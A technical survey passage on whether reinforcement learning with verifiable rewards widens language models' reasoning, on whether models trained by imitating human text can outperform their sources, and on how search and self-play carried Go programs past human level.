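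Karan and Du report that single answers drawn this way were about as accurate as those of a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes more accurate. The base model's parameters never changed, so gains of that size don't require new ability. The result leaves open whether reinforcement learning can add ability, since it covers only single-attempt scores on tasks where the base model already gave sound chains of reasoning a fair probability. The rewriting also takes extra computation for every question, which later papers try to reduce. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), for example, uses the uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions to guide the sampling.

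### Right answers by luck

The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is to reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model that guesses more widely than its trained version could therefore overtake it without reasoning any better.

Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by hand. They took school word problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and read every chain of reasoning that reached the right answer. The base model had written at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On similarly hard AIME problems, the base model had done so for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

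*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, based on whether the reasoning is correct as well as the answer. The paper argues that RLVR does promote correct reasoning and that ordinary pass@k hides this.

The stricter score could reverse a crossover. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer to a hard problem in 2% of attempts, and a tenth of those chains are sound. The trained model reaches it in 1% of attempts, and nine-tenths of those chains are sound. Over 128 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of getting at least one right answer, compared with 72% for the trained model. If the reasoning must also be sound, the chance falls to 23% for the base model and 69% for the trained model.

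The hand checks covered only about 30 problems, but they suggest that sound chains of reasoning were not this rare among the base model's successes. Applying the stricter score to thousands of chains requires an automatic judge, which has the same weakness as any other imperfect verifier.

### How token limits create and hide a crossover

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (September 2026), Yang asked whether the crossovers were real. Scores for 100 and 101 attempts come from almost the same samples, so a few unusual problems can lower a model's scores at all large numbers of attempts. Yang therefore put a 95% confidence band around the entire curve of differences between the two models' scores, and counted a crossover only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one.

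Yang tested nine public models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per attempt. Four came from Yue and colleagues' study, and the curves visibly crossed for all four. But only one of the nine, Qwen2.5-7B, met the criterion. It did so by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and failed after a correction for the number of tests.

These failures are poor evidence that the other crossovers don't exist. For ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, Yang estimated that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each would have only about a one-in-five chance of revealing a loss of the size measured. Adding problems would raise that chance far more than adding attempts.

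Token limits also affected the result. An attempt that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as wrong, which penalises whichever model writes more. Yang tested another model of the same size, DeepScaleR, on the same 1,000 problems with three limits:

| Token limit | Base model's attempts cut off | DeepScaleR's attempts cut off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No crossover |
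| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible crossover that could be due to chance |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Certified crossover |

On programming tasks with a limit of only 2,000 tokens, the trained models reached the limit more often than the base model and scored lower even when each model had one attempt. Token limits probably had little effect on Yue and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5. In Yang's test of the same three models, the base versions reached the limit in fewer than 2% of attempts.

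For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set. Yang set the limit at 32,768 tokens and sampled 128 attempts per problem from four trained models and their base models. The last column below is derived from Yang's other figures.

| Trained model | One attempt: base → trained | Trained model's lead at 128 attempts | Problems solved only by the base model | Problems solved only by the trained model |
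|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% → 68% | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% → 72% | −2.1 points | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | 74% → 80% | +0.8 points | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% → 78% | −0.1 points | 22 | 21 |

The data supported a crossover for the two smaller models, with the trained model falling behind its base model starting somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. The data did not support a loss for either of the 7-billion-parameter models. All four trained models solved some problems that their base models missed, and missed some that their base models solved. Some of these differences are due to chance. Even if training leaves the success rate on a problem unchanged at 1 in 128, a set of 128 attempts will contain no success 37% of the time.

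### Problems locked onto a wrong answer

The trained model's late losses came from a small share of problems, between 2% and 3% in most of the comparisons that crossed. When Yang removed the problems that only the base model had solved, every crossover disappeared. When Yang instead removed the same number of the base model's hardest problems, regardless of how the trained model did on them, the two certified crossovers remained.

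Training can therefore have very different effects on problems that the base model finds equally hard. The base model solved each of two 2024 AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

On the locked problems, the trained model nearly always finished its reasoning and gave a properly formatted answer. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, the most common wrong answer accounted for more than half of the attempts at these problems. On one olympiad problem, whose correct answer was 179/250, the trained model identified the overlap it needed to correct for, but then expressed doubt and returned to 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts.

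For nine of the locked problems, Yang then gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model. With the first 128 tokens, none of 288 attempts succeeded. With the first 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution, 17% did, but ProRL still failed every attempt on five of the nine problems.

Yang relates this to how the base model's wrong answers are spread. Suppose the model has a 10% success rate on each of two problems. On the first, the other 90% of attempts all give the same wrong answer, while on the second they divide equally among nine different wrong answers. At α = 2, the power distribution squares these probabilities and rescales them, which cuts success on the first problem to 1.2% and leaves it at 10% on the second. Rewarding right answers instead raises the success rate, but only if the model produces a right answer during training.

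To compare training methods directly, Yang trained five copies of one base model with 1.5 billion parameters, four with GRPO and one on reference solutions. On 3,000 new problems, the GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, a gap small enough to be chance, while the copy trained on solutions solved 24 more than the base model. GRPO also reduced the average number of different answers per problem from about 18 to 4. With a single attempt, though, GRPO improved results about twice as much as training on reference solutions did.

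### Longer training and outside help

*ProRL* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reach if training runs long enough and covers a wide range of tasks. Simply continuing a run may not work. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run in which further training caused a sharp drop in programming scores. In other runs, scores levelled off while the model suddenly drifted away from the reference copy, which RLVR penalises it for departing from. To fix these problems, the researchers cleared the training algorithm's record of past updates and replaced the reference with the current model, so the penalty no longer pulled the model back towards an old starting point.

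Yang's measurements count against the claim for competition mathematics, where ProRL gained the most with a single attempt but showed a loss with 128 attempts. They are weaker evidence about other subjects. On two sets of programming tasks with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the measurements did not support a loss for either ProRL or DeepScaleR.

Longer training also can't by itself give GRPO a signal from problems on which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to supply the missing signal in three steps:

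1. Sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
2. Choose ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve in 256. Train the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these twenty.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on a selection of problems that includes the hardest ones but still yields some successes.

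They repeated the cycle three times on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, remeasuring the difficulty of every problem before each round. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

This result is hard to interpret because the models also learned from a teacher's worked solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can learn new methods from a stronger model's chains, and Cai and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a model that received the worked solutions without the reinforcement learning. But each model received only about 60 solutions, compared with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for distillation. Most likely, a few demonstrations made some problems solvable, and reinforcement learning then built on those successes. The AIME scores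 are also sensitive to small changes because each contest has only 30 problems, and with 256 attempts at each, some correct answers may be lucky.

### A theorem on the trade between one attempt and many

In an idealised form of RLVR, no problem would get harder. Let p be the base model's chance of solving a problem and q the trained model's. If training reaches the best balance between reward and a penalty of strength λ for drifting from the base model, then

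q / (1 − q) = e^(1/λ) · p / (1 − p)

If training multiplied the odds of success on every problem by the same factor, say 1,000, a success rate of 1% would become 91%, one in a million would become about one in a thousand, and zero would stay zero. Training would then only sharpen existing ability, and the original model would never overtake the trained one, however many attempts each was given. Success can fall on some problems only if improving on others reduces it, which happens in practice because all problems share the model's parameters.

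*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, October 2026) states this competition as a theorem. Liu represents a model as a fixed set of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem, and assumes that training can change only how often the model uses each strategy. The simplest version also assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other can, which Liu calls exclusive specialisation. A training step that raises the single-attempt score must then make the model use some strategy less often, so the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that depend on that strategy.

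For example, suppose strategy A always solves 90% of the problems, strategy B always solves the other 10%, and neither can solve the other's problems. Training moves the model from using A 90% of the time to using it 99% of the time. The single-attempt score rises from 82% to 89%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 20 attempts falls from 99% to 92%, because the model now rarely tries B.

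Specialisation makes the model worse on some problem unless one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, in which case the model can use it everywhere. For the curves to cross, the problems that are hardest for the base model must also be solvable only by strategies with below-average success across all problems. Training then reduces the use of every strategy that could solve them. If a more successful strategy can also solve them, the curves need not cross.

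Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". This is correct within Liu's theoretical model, but it follows largely from the assumptions. Liu assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates, which rules out the two possibilities in dispute: that training can invent a strategy, or that it can make the language model better at carrying one out. The theorem is more useful for explaining when crossovers should appear.

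Liu tested the idea on published scores for Qwen2.5-7B, without training any models. On one mathematics benchmark, GRPO led by 14.9 points at one attempt but trailed by 0.8 at 256. On MATH-500, the curves did not cross within 256 attempts. Liu treats these figures as an illustration because they cover only five numbers of attempts.

### From small open models to frontier training

The trained models in these comparisons have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most worked on short mathematics problems without tools. Yang's GRPO runs lasted only 100 updates, while DeepScaleR and ProRL trained for 17 to 30 times as many steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for far longer and from a far larger base model, and the same method failed on smaller base models. A stronger base model solves more hard problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more correct solutions to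 reward. Yang's two 7-billion-parameter models fit this pattern, but they were also trained differently from the smaller models, so size may not be the reason they avoided a crossover.

The base models in Yang's four-model comparison had already learned long reasoning from R1 by distillation. The results therefore show what a further round of reinforcement learning adds to such models, not what the whole process adds to a model trained only to predict text.

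A base model's reasoning ability is hard to measure. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a technical report from November 2026, found that the quality and length of the worked examples in the prompt can substantially change a base model's reasoning score. On harder problems, short examples can keep the model from reasoning for long enough. Without examples, base models often make formatting errors, so some of RLVR's gain in single-attempt accuracy may come from learning how to present an answer. Outsiders can't compare OpenAI's flagship models before and after reasoning training, because OpenAI doesn't release the base models.

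Long tasks also weaken the distinction between sharpening and new ability. Suppose a job takes 200 steps, all of which must go right, and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will finish about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, the model will finish 13% of the time. The improvement at each step is sharpening, but no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would complete the job. Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may need this kind of extended interaction to produce new abilities. Yang notes that nobody has settled how crossovers behave when models use tools or work over many turns.

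## Can a model that only imitates human text outperform the people who wrote it?

If imitating human text can't make a base model more capable than the people who wrote it, any ability beyond theirs must come from later training or from search.

The argument that imitation limits a model to human ability is based on the pretraining loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text. Suppose that 30% of the people who write about some question get it wrong. A perfect imitator will also get it wrong 30% of the time. A model that always gave the right answer would have a higher loss, because it would assign no probability to the wrong answers in the text.

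Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this argument into a proof. They call everyone whose answers the model imitates an expert, however weak. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x), and a randomly chosen expert answers each question in the training data. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, the model with the lowest loss is the exact average of the k experts:

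f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Let R(f) be the average reward for answers drawn from f, such as the share that is correct. Then

R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the largest R(fᵢ)

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues use the word "transcendence" for a model that scores higher than the best expert in its data. A model that samples from the exact average never does, and making it larger doesn't help.

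### Lowering the temperature

The proof covers sampling at a temperature of 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, the one the experts give most often. In effect, it takes a majority vote among them.

Suppose three experts are each right 60% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and every question has one right answer and one wrong one. All three are right on 0.6³ = 21.6% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. A model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 still scores 60%, because when two of the three agree, it gives their answer only two-thirds of the time. With 11 independent experts, the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right 98% of the time.

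If the three experts always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as one expert alone. If they share only some mistakes, a misconception might make everyone miss the same 30% of questions, and then no number of voters can score above 70%. Voting over sampled chains and lowering the temperature both reinforce popular mistakes. If 60% of writers believe a myth, a model at a temperature near zero repeats it every time instead of 60% of the time.

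Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform even a single expert it imitates if the expert's mistakes are random. For example, an expert who picks the best of ten answers half the time and otherwise chooses blindly is right 55% of the time and gives each wrong answer 5% of the time. Sampling from the model at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which makes the model right 93% of the time.

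The benefit can be larger when a model writes out many steps, because small error rates compound. Even if the people it imitates often make a mistake somewhere in a long calculation, a model that always takes the most common next step could get the right answer nearly every time, as long as the most common step is the right one at each point.

*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that a language model's performance is limited by the wisdom of the crowd, not by that of its individual members. It cites the 787 guesses of an ox's weight that Francis Galton collected at a fair in 1906. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. A reader replied that combining guesses works only if people's errors are mostly noise, and that nobody had ruled out that they are mostly bias.

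Treating unusual words as noise is also questionable for writing. Another reader mentioned a blogger who tries to make each sentence as surprising as possible. The essay's author recalled a venture capital firm that refused to invest when all its partners were in favour. A vote is a good way to estimate a weight, but it will usually discard the best choice when few people would make that choice.

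### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess, because players have ratings and a program can judge every move. They used games from the website Lichess, whose archive for January to October 2023 holds about a billion. They trained separate transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the text of the game record without receiving the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

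Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker levels. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game.

| Highest rating in the training games | Playing strength at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | Around 1500 |
| 1300 | Around 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its data |

On this rating scale, a player rated 1500 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. The model's advantage over its training data disappeared at higher temperatures, as the proof predicts.

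Weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the model gives each blunder only a small probability, and sampling at a low temperature removes these blunders. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.001 for the model trained on the weakest players, the estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, mostly because of large improvements in a few positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

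To explain why the third model did no better than its data, the researchers measured how varied the players' moves were. For each common position, they calculated the entropy of the moves played and divided it by its largest possible value:

H = −Σ p(move) · log₂ p(move) / log₂(number of legal moves)

If players choose equally often among four legal moves, the entropy H is 1. If 97% of players choose the same move and 1% choose each of the others, H is 0.12. Average entropy was highest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and lowest in those of players rated up to 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Stronger players are more likely to have the same remaining weaknesses, which a vote can't remove.

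This explanation fits the results, but the results come from three models. The entropy figures also leave out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position in the data is unique. And a rating of 1500 is far below the ratings of the best human players. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

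Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, separates four standards that people tend to run together. Each compares the model's average squared error with a different human benchmark:

| Standard | The model's error must be no larger than |
|---|---|
| Weak | the average person's error |
| Medium | the error of the average of everyone's answers |
| Strong | the error of the best single person over all questions |
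| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each particular question |

Transcendence means meeting the strong standard, but averaging people's guesses is enough to meet the weak one. For example, if two people guess 90 and 120 when the truth is 100, their squared errors are 100 and 400, with a mean of 250. The average of their guesses is 105, which has a squared error of 25.

Cunningham uses a formal model to identify five ways an imitator could outperform people. Two of these, reducing noise and combining specialists' knowledge, can meet the first three standards. The super-strong standard would require one of the other three: filling gaps between what different people know, making better assumptions about hidden patterns, or using knowledge that people have but can't express. In 2023, Cunningham found little evidence that models met this standard, partly because many benchmarks treat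 human answers as the truth, so an answer better than the human one counts as wrong.

### People who write about what they know

The proof of the ceiling assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In practice, lawyers write more about law than doctors do, so a model that imitates text about law mostly imitates lawyers.

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right on 90% of questions in their own field and 50% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%, so it beats both without any vote. It still does worse than the lawyer on law, so it doesn't meet the super-strong standard.

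Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. For two experts a and b, they prove that the model can outperform both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected reward on question x, g is the probability that text about x comes from that expert, and E is the average over the test questions. The condition is that whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. If the doctor wrote 90% of the text about law and the lawyer 90% of the text about medicine, the model would score 54%, well below either expert. Cunningham gives astrology as a real example. Most people who write about the character of Virgos believe in astrology, and in October 2023 GPT-4 answered a question about it with a matter-of-fact list of traits.

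To test the idea, Abreu and colleagues made up facts about fictional people and places, so that nothing a model had learned in pretraining could help. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained GPT-2 on them. In the first experiment, the experts' errors were random. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model got more than 80% right at a temperature of 0, but did only about as well as a single expert at a temperature of 1.

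In the second experiment, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. A parameter α controlled how closely experts kept to those areas. An expert who knew a share s of an area's facts wrote a fact from that area with probability α·s + (1 − α). At α = 0.9, experts were ten times as likely to write a fact from an area they knew completely as from one they knew nothing about. With enough experts and a high α, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. But the researchers chose α, and nobody has measured how well people on the internet keep to what they know.

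### Combining facts that nobody holds together

Selection still requires at least one person to know the answer. Abreu and colleagues removed that condition in their third experiment. For example, one expert might know which country a composer was born in, and another might know that country's currency, but neither could name the currency of the composer's birthplace. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the experts' single facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts where one expert knew both halves. They then tested it on two-step facts that combined different experts' knowledge.

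| Method | Accuracy on facts that no expert knew |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple word associations | 20% |
| Answering at once | 34% |
| Answering at once, with more varied wording in the training text | 37% |
| Writing the intermediate fact first | over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all of the single facts but lacked the ability to join them in one pass. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the intermediate fact turns the problem back into skill selection, because for each half there is an expert who knows it. Prystawski and colleagues argue that chains of thought help by linking facts that never appear together, which leads to the same expectation. Long inference therefore helps an imitator, because each step can draw on a different person's knowledge.

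By design, no expert could answer these questions except by luck, so an imitator came close to the super-strong standard here. However, a person who could look up both facts could also answer them easily. Abreu and colleagues also say their framework leaves out skill discovery, in which a model would learn something that isn't a combination of what its sources knew.

Cunningham gives examples from real models, though none is decisive. Only about 0.02% of GPT-3's training text, or 35 million words, was in Catalan, yet the model answered questions in Catalan fairly well. It could presumably tell Catalan speakers things that none of them knew, though speakers of other languages did. Models can also write a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, which perhaps no living person could do as well without help. Cunningham could not find a clear factual question that a language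 model answered reliably and no human could.

### Patterns and judgements that people can't put into words

Some texts record things that their writers didn't understand. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws behind them. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a web page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an imaginary AI that has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Training would reward it for working out how Mars moves, although Brahe never did. The ceiling argument doesn't apply, because the entries depend on where the planets are rather than on Brahe's theories.

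Whether a model shows what it has learned may depend on the prompt. Cunningham gives the example of a model that has found a better pattern in the positions of Venus than astronomers know. If asked directly for the planet's position, the model might still answer as an astronomer would. If the prompt is instead the start of an observation record, such as "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model should use the pattern it found.

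It is uncertain whether training finds such patterns. According to the page about Brahe, language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Cunningham notes that researchers have found since the 1950s that a much simpler model, a linear regression on a few measurements, can beat experts at clinical judgements. But Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people this way.

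People also know more than they can express, so someone may recognise a good summary without being able to write one. A model that learns to predict such judgements captures that knowledge, which a program can then use to search for better summaries. In one study Cunningham cites, people preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time. He cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters valued. The model also went beyond pure imitation, since it had to learn from ratings as well as text.

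### When predicting is harder than writing

In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, disputes the ceiling argument on the grounds that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A model in training has to assign a high probability to the exact text that a person wrote, while the writer only had to produce some text.

His clearest example is a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a short scrambled code. Calculating the code is quick, but there is no known practical way to recover the text from it. The internet probably contains a list that gives each code followed by its original text. The person who made the list started with the text and only had to calculate the codes, but a model predicting the list would see each code first and would have to reverse the function to predict the text.

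Multiplication is a small example of the same problem. A writer multiplies 83 by 97 and prints "8,051 = 83 × 97". A model that has read only "8,051 =" must find the factors to predict what comes next. Nobody can factor numbers hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time.

Less artificial cases include the results section of a scientific paper, which reports what happened in an experiment, and an essay that someone revised for days. Even mistakes can be hard to predict, since predicting them may require understanding both the problem and the person. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task doesn't become easy once a model reaches human level. A model that predicts as well as people can still lower its loss by predicting better.

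The argument shows that the objective doesn't limit a model to human ability, but not that any model will get far beyond it. A reader objected that what a loss function rewards reveals little about what a system of limited size will learn. People who would gain a great deal by predicting lottery numbers still can't. A model is especially unlikely to learn hashes, because an almost correct method predicts the text no better than a completely wrong one. With a limited number of parameters, a model lowers its loss more by learning common facts and phrases.

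Some text is also unpredictable in principle. In the comments on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, Yudkowsky proposed training a model on scientific papers up to 2010 and asking it to write papers with titles and dates from 2020. A reader replied that nothing in earlier papers determines the properties of an undiscovered bacterium. Another answered that some discoveries can be inferred, as when Darwin correctly deduced from the shape of an orchid that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist. A better scientist would predict some of the 2020 papers more accurately than other people would, but not all of them.

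### People against models at next-token prediction

By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token of ordinary web text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token in passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. After each guess, the players saw the correct token and guessed the one after it. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with about a thousandth as many parameters, beat every player. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

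Part of the gap exists because people are unfamiliar with how text is split into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

They also estimated human perplexity, which takes the whole probability distribution into account. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so 54 people judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next. By this estimate, people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The estimate is rough because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and people who judge language well may be bad at expressing their confidence as a percentage.

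Much of the models' lead may be stored knowledge, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out, and a good next-token predictor may still plan poorly. Knowing thousands of names and local facts gives a model an advantage over any one person in guessing the next word of a news story, but a long proof needs a different kind of ability.

### Whether the ability reaches the text

GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than the people it could beat at predicting the next token. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to account for every plausible next token, while a writer needs only one good continuation. A model may therefore use much of its capacity on details that readers would never notice.

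The proof by Zhang and colleagues implies that, at a temperature of 1, a perfect predictor of moves by players rated 1000 plays at their average level, even if predicting their moves takes a far deeper understanding of chess than they have. This is because the model reproduces the blunders it predicts. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay concluded more generally that text showing abilities beyond those of every source would itself be a prediction error.

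Prediction tests also have the model continue human text, but when it writes, it has to continue its own. One mistake can then lead to more, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Another reader described how ChatGPT, while analysing a chess game, would write that the queen had been captured when it hadn't, and then carry on as if it had been.

This objection is strongest for essays, arguments and chess moves, whose quality depends on the writer's own ability. It is much weaker when the writer got the answer from somewhere else. Brahe observed the position of Mars, and the person who listed the hashes already had the original texts. A model that could predict such entries would show its ability by continuing the text. Between these extremes, a lower temperature or a different prompt can bring out some of what the model has learned. For example, if game records state the winner before the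 moves, a prompt stating that white won can lead the model to produce better moves for white than those in a typical game.

Reasoning at length can help or hurt the predictions of a model that only imitates human text. Asked how a news story will end, the model can answer at once, using patterns in old stories that no writer has described. It can also write out an analyst's reasoning first. The written steps let it work through more of the problem, but it will tend to reason as analysts do, and may leave out patterns it could have used in an immediate answer.

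## Can search carry a model past human level?

The main argument that search can carry a model past human level comes from the board game Go, where programs that started by imitating people went on to beat the world's best players. Those programs looked ahead before each move and also trained on their own games. Both methods matter for language models. A model trained by RLVR no longer only imitates, so there are two separate questions: how far search can take a fixed imitator, and how far a model can get if it also trains on what the search finds.

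### From imitation to AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a DeepMind program built around a network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network learned to predict the human player's next move, much as a language model learns to predict the next token in pretraining, and it was right 57% of the time.

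Several versions of the program were rated on the Elo scale, where a player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 200 points gives a 76% chance of winning.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network, no search | 1,517 |
| Search using only networks that imitate people | 2,416 |
| The same search plus a value network trained on self-play | 2,890 |
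| Fan Hui, the European champion | 2,908 |
| The full program spread over many machines | 3,140 |

The search was a form of Monte Carlo tree search. In the version without a value network, it judged a position by playing the game out quickly with imitated moves and seeing who won. This raised the imitation network's rating by 900 points. Against Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program, the network won 8% of its games on its own and 98% with search. Crazy Stone had a strong amateur rank on the same server, so search probably made the network stronger than many of the people it had imitated. But the ratings imply that even with search, the network would have beaten Fan Hui only about once in 18 games.

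The value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position, closed nearly all of that gap. It learned from 30 million positions in games the program played against itself after reinforcement learning had improved its choice of moves. AlphaGo therefore reached professional level partly by using data that no person had produced.

The network trained to imitate people worked better for suggesting moves to explore than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. RLVR narrows a language model's answers in a similar way.

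### Training on the results of search

For AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced in October of that year, the company dropped the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network that moved at random and repeated this cycle:

1. In each position, run 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and count how often the search tries each move.
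2. Choose a move according to those counts, and play on until the rules decide the winner.
3. Train the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner.
4. Use the improved network to guide the next games.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search tries them 320, 1,200 and 80 times. The counts correspond to 20%, 75% and 5%, so training shifts the network towards B. The next search starts with B as the favourite and can spend its simulations on what comes after it. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the training loss is

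(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v the result the network predicted, π(a) the search's probability for move a, and p(a) the network's. The second part is the loss from pretraining, except that the network now imitates its own search instead of a person. Silver and colleagues call search a "policy improvement operator", meaning a procedure that takes a way of playing and returns a better one.

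After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. That is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using search on 176 graphics processors. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185. The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, was rated 3,739.

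Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that human data can limit how strong a system trained this way becomes. Any such limit can be well above human level if the system then trains through self-play. For example, AlphaGo Master, a related program that used human games, beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online before losing to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11.

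### Search levels off unless training absorbs it

Without further training, search improves play quickly at first, but the gains soon shrink. In the 2016 tests, doubling AlphaGo's search threads from 1 to 2 added 190 rating points, while going from 16 to 32 added 89. Once the program ran on many machines, 60% more hardware added only 28 points. The number of continuations grows exponentially with depth, so if a program examined all 250 moves in each position, 1,000 times as much computation would let it search just over one move deeper. A better network helps more, because it lets the program skip most of those moves.

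Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between computation used for training and computation used for search. He trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. For each trained network, strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew from 1 position to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, a player with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength.

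Whether extra training saves compute overall depends on how often people will use the network. Suppose training takes as much compute as a million searches. Ten times the training adds the equivalent of 9 million searches and cuts the compute for each later search by 14/15, so it breaks even after about 9.6 million searches. Jones had expected search to improve play with much less compute than training, since search needs to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them. But a trained network can reuse what it learned, while search has to start again in every position.

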